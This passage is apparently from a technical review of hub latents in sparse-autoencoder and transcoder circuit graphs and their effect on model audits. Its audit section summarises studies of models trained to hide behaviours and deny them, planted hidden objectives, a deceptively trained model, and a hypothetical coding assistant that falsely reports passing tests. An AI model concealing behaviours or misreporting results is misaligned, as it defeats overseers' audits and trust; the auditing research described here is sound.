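The methods so far look for false links after training, whereas sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders learn during training which links to keep. Each virtual weight has a switch that is either 0 or 1, and the training loss includes a penalty for every switch that is on. A link is kept only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty, so each latent depends on only a few earlier ones. Unlike TWERA, this method can keep a negative weight between two latents that never fire together.

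The switches take a lot of memory. Two layers with 16,384 latents each have about 268 million possible links, and a 26-layer model has 325 pairs of layers, for a total of about 87 billion links. The simpler network may also work differently from the original. Turner and colleagues cite a related experiment in which researchers trained a language model itself to have few weights. The resulting circuits were small and readable but could misrepresent the model's computation.

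Hubs can also occur when connections are sparse. If each of 16,384 latents keeps 100 incoming links, the earlier latents average 100 outgoing links each, but one of them can still have thousands, as with nearest-neighbour lists.

### Whether false links gather on a few latents

These studies establish that limited dimensions create false links. Those links need not be concentrated on a few latents, as the even arrangement of three features shows.

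Spurious links could still concentrate on a few targets if their encoder vectors are longer than others, which many SAEs allow. Consider an example with 16,384 sources in random directions, where a link is drawn when a virtual weight exceeds four standard deviations for a typical target. A typical target then has 0.5 incoming links on average, but one whose encoder vector is 1.5 times as long has about 63. A shared mean among the decoder directions could have a similar effect, because an encoder vector that leans towards that mean receives above-average weights from the latents as a whole. Neither calculation shows that trained transcoders have such hubs.

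To find out whether false links are concentrated on certain latents, researchers would have to count each latent's false links, separately for incoming and outgoing ones. A link would count as false if its weight is large but the two latents never fire together, or if its helpfulness is zero or negative beyond sampling error. If a million false links were scattered at random over 16,384 latents, the average would be 61 per latent, and almost every latent would have between 35 and 90. Latents with many hundreds would be evidence of concentration. Researchers would also have to count each latent's helpful links, since a latent with many false links might have many links of every kind.

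The published results do not settle the matter. Turner and colleagues give totals by type of weight and examples from individual latents, while Ameisen and colleagues pool the weights of their 1,000 latents. Kendiukhov counts links for each latent, with a mean of 343, but these are ablation effects, not virtual weights. The one-layer transformer would be a practical place to start. Each of its 4,096 latents has 4,096 weights to output tokens, and these weights can be tested with little compute using the formula for helpfulness.

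## Hubs in circuits found by ablation and attribution

Ablating a latent tests whether it affects another latent, whereas a virtual weight between them only indicates that it could. Graphs of ablation effects should therefore contain fewer false links than graphs of virtual weights. In the most complete map of ablation effects, which covers the biological model Geneformer, Kendiukhov interpreted the most connected latents as bottlenecks. This interpretation depends on what an edge in the map measures.

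### The Geneformer map

Geneformer reads a cell as a list of genes ranked by activity, with one token per gene. It has 18 layers, each with an SAE of 4,608 latents, and at most 32 of these are active at any token. Kendiukhov took the 4,065 latents in layer 5 that fired on at least 0.1% of tokens and ablated them one at a time in 20 cells. For every latent in layers 6, 11 and 17, Kendiukhov recorded the change $\Delta$ in each cell and divided the mean change by its standard deviation across cells:

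$$d = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta}$$

This is a form of Cohen's $d$, a common measure of effect size. The map has an edge between two latents if $|d|$ is above 0.5 and the change has the same sign in more than 70% of cells. Kendiukhov calls the share of cells with the same sign "consistency".

The result was 1,393,850 edges. The ablated latents had a mean of 343 edges and a median of 284. Eight had none, 72 had more than 1,000, and the largest hub, a latent associated with suppressing gene expression, had 2,138.

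Kendiukhov describes this as 27 times as many edges as in an earlier, selective tracing. For that study, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, ablated 120 latents with rich biological annotations, 30 in each of four layers. The figure of 52,116 edges used in the comparison covers all four layers, although the study's totals for the separate layers add up to 164,872. A fairer comparison uses layer 5 alone:

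| | Selective tracing | Exhaustive map |
|---|---|---|
| Latents ablated in layer 5 | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Edges | 41,684 | 1,393,850 |
| Edges per ablated latent | 1,389 | 343 |
| Edges per ablated latent, per later layer | 116 | 114 |
| Edges per ablated latent in layer 6 | 191 | 171 |
| Edges per ablated latent in layer 17 | 62 | 63 |

The mean is lower in the exhaustive map almost entirely because of the number of layers, as the counts per layer are almost the same. Kendiukhov instead suggests that the smaller number of cells may explain it.

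### How concentrated the edges are

The edges are only modestly concentrated in hubs. Based on a sum of the published counts, the 72 latents with more than 1,000 edges make up 1.8% of the ablated latents and have 6% to 7% of the edges. In Pythia's next-token predictions, by comparison, about 1% of the vocabulary filled 65% of the places in the neighbour lists.

The measured distribution has a lighter tail than an exponential distribution with the same mean, which would put about 220 latents above 1,000 edges and the largest at around 3,000. Kendiukhov calls the measured distribution heavy-tailed, but even an exponential distribution does not have a heavy tail.

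Kendiukhov also calls the map "reminiscent of" scale-free networks but does not test this. In a scale-free network, at least among the best-connected nodes, the number of nodes with more than $x$ edges falls as a fixed power of $x$, so doubling $x$ always divides that number by the same factor. In Geneformer, 759 latents have more than 500 edges, 72 have more than 1,000 and 2 have more than 2,000. The first doubling divides the number by about 11 and the second by 36. Two latents are too few to estimate the second factor precisely, but these counts do not support a scale-free distribution.

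Eight of the 20 largest hubs had no biological annotation, which Kendiukhov presents as evidence that selecting annotated latents misses important ones. It does miss some hubs, but most of the top 20 are annotated. Since 46% of all the ablated latents had no annotation, one would expect about nine without one in a random 20, so annotation seems to be unrelated to the number of edges.

### How many edges chance could produce

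With only 20 cells, some changes will agree in sign by accident. The published definitions allow a rough estimate of how often, if $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the changes. (Kendiukhov calls it a "pooled" standard deviation, which could also mean the spread of the activations themselves, but the described procedure keeps a running mean and variance only for the changes.)

Suppose an ablation has no real average effect on a later latent, and the change in each cell is random and normally distributed. A $d$ of 0.5 over 20 cells corresponds to a t-statistic of $0.5\sqrt{20} \approx 2.24$. Chance alone would produce one at least this large, in either direction, about 3.8% of the time. The consistency rule requires at least 15 of the 20 cells to agree, which removes about half of those cases, so roughly 2% of all pairs would become edges by chance.

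There are about 56 million pairs ($4{,}065 \times 3 \times 4{,}608$), so chance could produce about 1.1 million edges, compared with the 1.39 million in the map.

The true number of chance edges must be lower than the estimate, which implies about 90 chance edges per ablated latent in each later layer, because layer 17 has only 63 edges of any kind. Many later latents are probably inactive in most cells, so their activations do not change. The selective tracing used 200 cells, where a $d$ of 0.5 corresponds to a t-statistic of 7 and almost no edges arise by chance. It still found similar numbers of edges per layer, which suggests that chance edges are few, unless the annotated latents in that study have more real effects than most.

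Independent chance edges cannot explain the hubs. They would average about 260 per latent, with a standard deviation of 16. They could make up much of a typical latent's total, but they could not produce a total of 2,138.

### What a causal edge does not rule out

An ablation edge rules out some of the geometric explanations discussed so far. Two latents that never fire together may have similar directions or a large virtual weight between them, but ablating an inactive source changes nothing. Edges also can't arise just from filling a fixed-length neighbour list, because a latent may have no edges at all.

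Overlap between directions remains a possible cause. Removing latent $s$ subtracts $h_s d_s$ from the residual stream, which later layers also read. Leaving aside the rescaling done by normalization, the change in the input to a later latent $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = -\,h_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t) + \text{changes computed by the layers in between}$$

The first term is again the virtual weight multiplied by the activation. It affects every later latent whose encoder vector overlaps with the removed direction, whether or not the model uses that overlap, so an effect caused by the intervention can still be interference.

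The way $d$ is calculated makes this worse. If the first term dominates and the later latent is active, the change has the same sign in every cell, and the size of the overlap cancels out of the ratio. For example, if the source's activation has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 across cells, $d$ has a magnitude of 2 whether the overlap is 0.5 or 0.005. A $d$ of 2 therefore shows that the effect is consistent across cells, but it doesn't show that the effect is large. Small overlaps may still fail to produce edges when changes from the layers in between outweigh them.

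A source with large, steady activations can therefore have edges to many later latents without being important to any of them. To have any edges, a source must also be active in at least 15 of the 20 cells, because an edge requires a change of the same sign in that many. Kendiukhov does not report how the number of edges varies with a latent's frequency or activation size, so these could account for much of the difference between hubs and other latents.

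The TopK rule, which caused most of the error in Li's linear predictions for Pythia-70M, may also create edges. In Geneformer, a latent close to the cutoff may respond to almost any disturbance, which could explain some hubs with many incoming edges. In the selective tracing, several latents in layer 16 each changed in response to 88 to 93 of the 120 ablations, which Kendiukhov interprets as evidence that this layer integrates information from many sources.

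There is some evidence against a purely random explanation. In 80% of the selective tracing's edges, ablating the earlier latent lowered the later latent's activation. Random overlaps would raise activations about as often as they lower them. We would expect this imbalance if later latents depended on earlier ones, but a direction shared by many latents could also produce it.

A comparison with co-activation adds less than it seems to. Between 91% and 95% of the later latents affected by an ablation also appeared as targets in a separate co-activation graph, and Kendiukhov concludes that the two methods validate each other. But the co-activation graph included nearly every latent in those layers:

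| Layers | Affected latents also in the co-activation graph | All latents in the co-activation graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.7% | 91.3% |

A random set of latents would have matched almost equally well.

A better control would subtract a vector of the same length in a random direction, at the same tokens, and count how many later latents change. If a hub has 2,000 edges and the random vector has 1,800, most of the hub's edges reflect how much the ablation disturbs the model. If the random vector has only 100, most of the hub's edges depend on its direction.

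### Are the hubs bottlenecks?

A latent with many effects is a bottleneck only if information has no other route, so removing a bottleneck should damage the model's output much more than removing a similar latent with few edges. Kendiukhov predicts that Geneformer may be fragile to the removal of its roughly 70 largest hubs, but neither study tests this.

Edge counts alone cannot show whether a latent affects the output, because a latent can slightly change 2,000 others without changing the output. In a separate experiment, Kendiukhov amplified 14 latents that track how mature a cell is. Even at five times their normal activation, they changed the measure of the model's predicted cell state by only about 0.001 to 0.003. These latents were not chosen as hubs, but the result shows how little one latent may affect the output.

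Kendiukhov also reports that the model is highly redundant, which would count against bottlenecks. If other latents carry the same information, it does not have to flow through the hub. The evidence comes from ablating latents together and comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones:

$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A|+|d_B|+|d_C|}$$

The average ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three from the same biological pathway. Kendiukhov interprets values below 1 as redundancy.

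Effects that add up would give almost the same ratios even if no latent were redundant. Suppose three ablations each change a later latent by an average of $m$ with standard deviation $s$, and the changes are independent. Together they change it by an average of $3m$, but the standard deviation grows only to $\sqrt{3}\,s$. The joint $d$ is then $\sqrt{3}\,m/s$, and the ratio is $\sqrt{3}/3 \approx 0.58$. For two latents, the ratio is $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$.

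The reported ratios therefore don't establish whether the latents are redundant. In several groups, ablating the third latent after the other two added very little, which could mean that the latents are redundant or that the third has a weak effect on its own. Comparing the mean changes without dividing by their standard deviations would distinguish these possibilities.

A latent's edge count depends on the dictionary and the input cells as well as the model. When Kendiukhov repeated the selective tracing with SAEs trained on several tissues, the largest hub was a latent for histone modification instead of one for the Golgi apparatus. Part of this difference comes from the choice of latents to ablate. Switching to cells from other tissues while keeping the same dictionary reduced the number of edges by a factor of three to five.

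### How an attribution graph is built

Attribution graphs avoid thousands of separate ablations by calculating contributions directly. Ameisen and colleagues build one for a single prompt in these steps:

1. Run the model and record which transcoder latents are active at each token. Each pair of token and active latent becomes a node.
2. Add nodes for the input tokens, for the most likely output tokens, and for the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. The last of these are called error nodes, and they make the replacement match the original model exactly on this prompt.
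3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors.
4. Give the edge from $s$ to $t$ the weight $A_{s\to t} = h_s\,w_{s\to t}$. Here $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight on this prompt, including paths through the frozen attention heads.

A latent must be active to be the source of an edge. This requirement removes virtual weights between latents that are not active together on the prompt, but overlap between latents that are both active remains.

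The next steps prune the graph:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide each node's incoming weights by their sum. They then add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $\hat{A}$.
2. Add up the influence along paths of every length, using the identity

$$B = \hat{A}+\hat{A}^2+\hat{A}^3+\cdots = (I-\hat{A})^{-1}-I$$

3. Calculate each node's total influence on the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities.
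4. Sort the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they account for 80% of the total.
5. Score each remaining edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the top edges until they account for 98%.

One can picture a node's influence score as the expected number of times a random walk visits it. The walk starts at the output and moves backwards, following each incoming edge with a probability equal to that edge's share.

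These thresholds, which Ameisen and colleagues chose by hand, typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. In ablations on 20 prompts, a latent's influence score predicted the size of the change in output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did, which gives the score some causal support.

### How pruning can favour general latents

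The score measures how much a latent contributes to an answer, not whether it favors that answer over another. A latent that is active on most prompts and supports every plausible answer can therefore rank above the one that determines which answer the model gives.

In this invented example, a model has to choose between "an" and "a", and only two latents contribute:

| Latent | Adds to the score of "an" | Adds to the score of "a" | Share of influence |
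|---|---|---|---|
| An article comes next | 4 | 4 | 85% |
| The noun will be "accountant" | 1 | 0 | 15% |

The model gives "an" a probability of 73%, which would fall to 50% without the second latent, so this latent is the whole reason for the preference. But pruning would remove it because the first latent already exceeds the 80% threshold.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe a similar real case in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where choosing "an" requires anticipating "accountant". Only a small share of the influence in the transcoder graphs ran through latents for the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest ran through latents that recognize the need for an article and promote both "a" and "an". Yet setting the planned-word latents to zero made the correct article less likely when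 it was "an", and multiplying their activations by five greatly improved results on "an" sentences that a model had got wrong. Pruning didn't remove these latents from the graphs, but an auditor who started with the most influential nodes could still overlook them.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested influential latents more directly in Gemma-2-2B. On prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they tried to make the model name another state's capital by suppressing latents for the first state and amplifying latents for the second. The swap succeeded for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states when they chose latents by what these responded to across several related prompts. It succeeded for 4.2% when they chose the most influential latents, matching the total influence of the first method, and for 0.7% when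 they chose latents at random.

The influential latents may still be important. A latent for "name a capital" may be necessary for every answer, but it is the same for Texas and California, so swapping it cannot change the answer from one capital to the other. The experiment shows that a latent's influence is a poor guide to its specific content.

### Links and influence in pruned graphs

Pruning can also create hubs by keeping more edges at some nodes than at others. An edge's score is the share of its target's input that it supplies, multiplied by the target's influence. An edge that supplies 1% of the input to a target with an influence of 0.2 scores 0.002. If the target's influence is only 0.002, an edge must supply all of the input to reach the same score. The cutoff therefore keeps many weak edges into influential latents and removes fairly strong edges into less influential ones, which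 explains some of the difference in their numbers of links.

Before pruning, the number of links is of little use for identifying hubs, because most possible links are present. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, built similar graphs for FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. After they merged nodes for the same latent at different positions, a typical graph had 900 to 1,000 nodes and 270,000 to 410,000 edges. A graph of that size without loops can have at most 400,000 to 500,000 edges, so no latent could have many times the average number.

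The same 80% and 98% thresholds reduced the nodes in these graphs by a factor of 2.4 and the edges by a factor of about 10. About two fifths of the nodes in these graphs accounted for 80% of the influence, compared with about a tenth in the language model graphs of Ameisen and colleagues. Influence seems more concentrated in the language models, but the figures are not directly comparable because Mazur and colleagues had already merged positions and limited their search to influential latents, and they kept all error nodes. None of these studies reports how many links each latent has, and the most influential nodes need not have the most links.

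A latent with few links can still be important. Attribution graphs are computed with attention patterns frozen, so they leave out any effect a latent has on where the model attends. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show why the model had chosen B. Ameisen and colleagues then found three latents that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these played a crucial role. Such latents could look marginal in a graph of direct contributions.

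### Whether the same latents recur

If a few latents are general bottlenecks, they should appear in the circuits for many prompts and tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests how often parts of a circuit recur in five models on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, working out which of two people receives an object, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions.

The researchers paired each of 1,000 prompts per task with an altered prompt that had a different answer. They estimated how much each unit contributed to the correct answer by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by a gradient, averaged over points between them. The top 10% of units formed the prompt's circuit $C_i$. Units that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task circuit $S$. The reuse score is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs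 to the task circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To test specificity, they ablated a task's own circuit and compared the loss of accuracy on that task with the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means that ablating the task's own circuit reduces accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit does on average.

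For Gemma-2-2B, they repeated the study with SAE latents. They inserted a dictionary of 16,384 latents after each of the 26 layers and kept each dictionary's reconstruction error fixed, so that the model's answers stayed the same until they ablated something. These are the results, with the gap given as a percentage of the original accuracy:

| Unit | Number of units | Reuse within a task | Specificity gap |
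|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 234 | 91% to 100% | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 425,984 | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Whole heads and MLP blocks behave as general-purpose components, since nearly the same ones appear in every circuit and ablating any task's circuit does similar damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, including 14 MLP blocks, belonged to all six task circuits.

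SAE latents do not follow this pattern. Their reuse ranged from 41% for addition down to 2–5% for Boolean logic and the science questions. When the researchers required a latent to appear in 75% of a task's prompts instead of 50%, reuse fell to 8.4% or less for every task. A larger dictionary with 65,536 latents per layer gave similar reuse on the three tasks they checked.

The average task circuit had only 226 latents, yet ablating a task's own circuit removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the accuracy on the colour and science questions. Ablating another task's circuit still removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks, so some latents may matter to several tasks. However, three of the six tasks are multiple-choice and could share latents for that format.

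Latents that recurred across prompts did not always determine the answer. For the task with two people, 256 latents appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits, but removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A search for hubs across these prompts would therefore find the template latents first.

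These results are evidence against a small set of latents carrying out every task, but they do not rule out always-active hubs. The scoring method compares two prompts, so a latent with the same activation on both scores zero, however much it contributes. Only about 10,700 to 31,100 latents per prompt received a score. An attribution graph has the opposite bias, because it counts a latent's full contribution even if that contribution would be the same for any answer.

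Two scoring methods can find different circuits even when both compare two prompts. The study also used relevance patching, which calculates the gradient differently. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

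## What hubs do to a model audit, and how to test for them

Most published audits rank latents by their activity or their effect on the output, without following links from one latent to another, so hubs in neighbour lists have few chances to change the results. The risk is greater when auditors browse a dictionary by similarity, give groups of latents a shared label or use a graph to decide what to read.

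### How audits find latents

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for latents behind unwanted answers at OpenAI. Their first model had learned to give inaccurate health information and then misbehaved more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of answers to the same prompts, one misaligned and one aligned, and gave each latent $i$ a score for each answer:

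$$\delta_i = -(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector at a prompt token, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to $a$. A high score means moving the activation back to its average along $d_i$ should make the answer less likely. For each latent, they subtracted the aligned answer's score from the misaligned answer's, and they kept the 100 latents with the largest average difference. They then steered the model with each of these latents and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. More of these latents changed the behaviour than did latents in a second set of 100, chosen by how much their activations differed between a misaligned and an aligned model.

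This method scores each latent by its connection to an output, so it doesn't use a neighbour list. Because both answers follow the same prompt, a latent that supports them equally gets a difference of zero. This removes the general latents that can dominate an attribution graph. Geometry still has some influence, because latents with nearly the same decoder direction get nearly the same score, so a group of near-duplicates could take many of the 100 places.

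One latent ranked first both in this model and in a second model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. It was also the strongest latent for steering towards either behaviour, which is causal evidence for its link to both. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative" because it fires most on heated political argument. An auditor who saw only its rank might have called it a misalignment latent.

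Winnicki and colleagues linked latents by co-activation and a form of virtual weight, but filtered them first. For graphs of biology concepts, they compared latents' activity on a biology textbook with their activity on history and geology textbooks, and shortlisted 30,000 that were typical of biology or concentrated in particular chapters. A language model then checked whether each latent's supposed concept was visible in example sentences, belonged to biology and was distinctive. In the resulting sentence-level graph, 87% of the total edge weight joined latents from the same chapter. Some of this is due to the filter, which favoured latents concentrated in particular chapters.

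Filtering removes many common latents before they can become co-activation hubs, but hubs can still form among the rest. To build a separate tree of concepts, Winnicki and colleagues link two latents only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, which removes "many one-sided hub connections". Their virtual-weight graph counts negative overlaps as zero, so chance overlaps between active latents add up instead of cancelling, and a latent that is often active can end up with many weak links.

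In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues measured how much a dictionary helps an audit. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. Researchers already use such agents in real audits. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three that were helping to audit Claude 4.

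The dictionary tool in *AuditBench* took the 50 most active latents at each token of 50 fixed prompts. A language model removed low-level and syntactic latents, then dropped tokens whose remaining latents had no common theme. The tool helped little overall, but on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the tool and 1 of 16 without it. With three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

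This tool ranks latents by activation and uses no neighbour lists, but its theme filter weakly links latents that are active at the same token. The filter could remove a latent for a rare harmful behaviour from the results because the other latents active at that token concern something else.

Another way to avoid general latents is to subtract what several models have in common. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one dictionary on four models and used it to reconstruct a fifth model's activations. They then trained a second dictionary on what the first could not reconstruct. To test the method, they gave Mistral and Qwen models hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The planted objective's latent ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, neither an ordinary SAE nor a dictionary shared by two models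 achieved this.

Common structure can still enter the second dictionary if the first dictionary reconstructs it badly. For Qwen, the first dictionary left 73% of the variance unexplained. Wu and Che had the most trouble with dimensions that contain extremely large activations.

*43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession* makes a comparison with an untuned model for a similar purpose, in an audit of a model that Anthropic trained to be deceptive. Forty-three latents differed between answers that concealed something and answers that confessed, even after a strict correction for the number of latents tested. Some of these differences came from the deceptive training, while others were amplified versions of ordinary language patterns that the base model already had.

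In the pre-release alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used a second model to describe activations in plain text. According to an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, they checked case studies against the training data, variations of the prompt and other interpretability techniques. These checks protect against errors caused by hubs because training data and model behaviour do not depend on distances between latents.

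### Four errors

A hub can make unrelated behaviours look connected. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) lists similarity search around known latents as a common way to explore a dictionary. An auditor who reads the ten nearest neighbours of a latent for flattery, then the ten nearest neighbours of each of those, covers 11 lists. If the lists were independent, a hub on 400 of a dictionary's 16,384 lists would have a 24% chance of appearing in at least one of the 11, and a hub on 6,500 lists would have a 99.6% chance. An auditor who finds the same hub again when starting from deception and from power-seeking may conclude that one mechanism underlies all three behaviours. Schnitzer and colleagues observed this kind of repetition in song recommendations, but that it also happens with latents is an inference.

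An antihub, by contrast, appears in no other latent's neighbour list, so an auditor searching through those lists cannot reach it. If it encodes a rare harmful behaviour, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model lacks that behaviour. Researchers have observed songs and images that neighbour searches cannot reach, but not a harmful latent that an audit missed for this reason.

Ranking by activation avoids the geometric problem but can still miss rare behaviours. One of the *AuditBench* models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that examine a model's internals helped to find this, probably because generic prompts seldom activate the relevant latents. Frequency filters can also cause an audit to miss rare behaviours. Winnicki and colleagues, for example, drop latents that are active in less than 0.05% of the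 target text.

Maps of a dictionary can favour hubs too. Marcílio-Jr and Eler mapped 36,864 latents by the similarity of their written explanations, choosing landmarks based on how often random walks between neighbours visited each latent. This rule is likely to select hubs and unlikely to select antihubs. Users can also search the map for isolated latents, which partly compensates for this.

Hubs can also spread wrong labels. Feldbauer and colleagues describe this as a general danger of neighbour graphs, and the classification trials showed it. That it can also happen in a dictionary is an inference. Suppose a hub labelled "deception" appears on 400 neighbour lists, only 30 of which belong to latents about deception. A program that copied the label to all 400 latents would mislabel 370 of them, and the auditor might report that 2.4% of the dictionary concerns deception.

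Automatic labelling makes such mistakes harder to notice. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), a language model grouped the latents in 1,000 attribution graphs by their descriptions, and another model flagged interesting graphs for people to review. In a test on capitals, the grouping recovered the intermediate reasoning step for 97 of 100 prompts. But it depends on the descriptions, so a label wrongly copied from a hub would pass to the whole group.

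Checking examples where only one of two linked latents fires can expose a misleading label. Winnicki and colleagues found that a latent described as "yellow" was linked to one for national parks. The link came mostly from sentences about Yellowstone, so it had nothing to do with the colour.

The last error is to spend an audit's limited time on generic latents because they have the most links. Researchers saw this problem with related rankings in the circuit experiments, where the most influential latents were poor targets for changing a specific answer, and the latents that recurred across prompts mostly represented the sentence template. Ranking by number of links may mislead auditors in the same way. This is an inference, although Kendiukhov did interpret the most connected latents in Geneformer as bottlenecks.

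*AuditBench* shows how much a misleading lead can hurt an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent access to summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool. In runs where the agent read them, it questioned the target model about a third as often as without the tool, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. The agent identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs with access to the summaries, compared with 60 without. A list of prominent but irrelevant latents could distract an agent in the same way, though hubs played no part in this result.

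However, generic latents sometimes matter. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained latents to represent how reasoning training had changed a model's MLP layers. About 48% of the latents looked generic, responding to punctuation or common words as latents in any language model do, and only 9% concerned reasoning. Removing the generic latents lowered average accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, while removing the reasoning latents lowered it by 2.9. There were about five times as many generic latents, so each one mattered less on average.

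A filter for formatting could also discard latents that matter to safety. For example, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* lists one latent for the start of an answer in question-and-answer text and another for quotations in official announcements. Setting generic latents aside and testing them as a group is safer than deleting them.

### How far interventions protect an audit

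One reply to these concerns is that good audits draw their conclusions from experiments rather than from neighbour lists. Auditors use some method to choose candidate features, then change each one and observe the model. Testing a nuisance hub may waste time, but the hub should fail the test.

The reply works well for the audits with the best causal evidence, because their results don't depend on how many links a latent has. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their steering results with the typical effects of random latents. Wu and Che eliminated the planted behaviour in all six combinations of objective and model, while matched controls stayed unaffected.

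However, interventions cannot recover a latent that was left off the list of candidates. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use dictionaries with two million latents, so a list of 100 covers 0.005% of them. Their ranking does not favour hubs, but a list built from neighbours would favour them and omit antihubs. This limits the reply most in the search for unknown concepts, where Peng and colleagues consider SAEs most useful.

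Ablation results can also be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They then checked whether each latent had a counterpart with a similar direction in a dictionary trained from a different random start. In five of their ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no counterpart, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

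The cause was a few extremely large activations, which put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Many latents can jointly reconstruct this direction while their other components cancel out. Removing one latent disrupts the cancellation and damages the model, even if the latent represents nothing in particular. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent outside the first principal component, they reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models they tested.

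Each dictionary uses different latents to represent the dominant direction, which explains why the important latents did not recur across dictionaries. When Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on activations without that direction, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents recurred in the affected models. In the two Gemma models, where the direction was less dominant, the important latents recurred even without this change.

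This kind of latent could pass a simple ablation test and look like a bottleneck. It would be less likely to pass a test that also measures damage on unrelated text and checks whether the result holds in a second dictionary.

### A test for one suspicious latent

Suppose a coding assistant sometimes claims that tests passed when they failed. An auditor starts from 25 latents related to deception in a dictionary of 16,384 live latents, and finds that one latent, H, is among the ten nearest neighbours of 11 of them. The auditor wants to know whether H is important or just a near neighbour of many latents. The numbers for H are invented.

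The auditor defines a link before counting any. Here, one latent links to another if the second is among the first's ten nearest latents by decoder cosine similarity. The auditor excludes dead latents.

The next step is to plot how many lists each latent is on. The average has to be 10. In this dictionary the median is 7, H is on 400 lists, the next highest latent is on 95, and 5% of latents are on none, so H is clearly a hub. If H had been on only 15 lists, its overall frequency would not explain why it appeared on 11 of the 25.

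**Random directions.** To see how much of the count comes from geometry, the auditor keeps H's direction and replaces all the others with random directions that have the same mean and covariance. Over 1,000 repetitions, H is on 150 lists on average, and usually on between 125 and 175. The mean and covariance therefore predict 150 of the 400 links, and the other 250 need another explanation. If the average had been about 400, the mean and covariance would have been enough to explain the whole count.

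The random directions must have length one, like the real ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) did this when it compared 40 released dictionaries with random controls, because changing vector lengths alone could shift its measure by more than the gap between any dictionary and its control. Scaling to length one can change the mean and covariance, so the auditor should check them again afterwards. This null model also has no clusters, and clusters among the real directions could account for some of the extra 250 links. A stricter version would match the mean and covariance within each cluster.

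**Shuffled activations.** A graph based on co-activation needs a different null model. The auditor can shift each latent's activation record by a random number of documents. This preserves how often the latent fires and how its firings bunch together, but breaks their alignment with the firings of other latents. Shuffling individual tokens would break up the bunches and change how many passages each latent appears in.

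Running random latents on the real activations is another option, but they can become hubs too. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the input to a latent with encoder direction $w$ into a fixed and a varying part:

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. Suppose $\mu$ is three times as long as a typical deviation from it, the deviations have no preferred direction, and each latent fires when its input is positive. Then about 22% of random latents fire on more than 99% of inputs, and another 22% on fewer than 1%.

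Matching the average number of active latents does not solve this. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matched that average using a random dictionary of 131,072 latents with one shared threshold, and 11% of the latents never fired in a sample. A separate threshold for each latent would let an auditor match how often each one fires.

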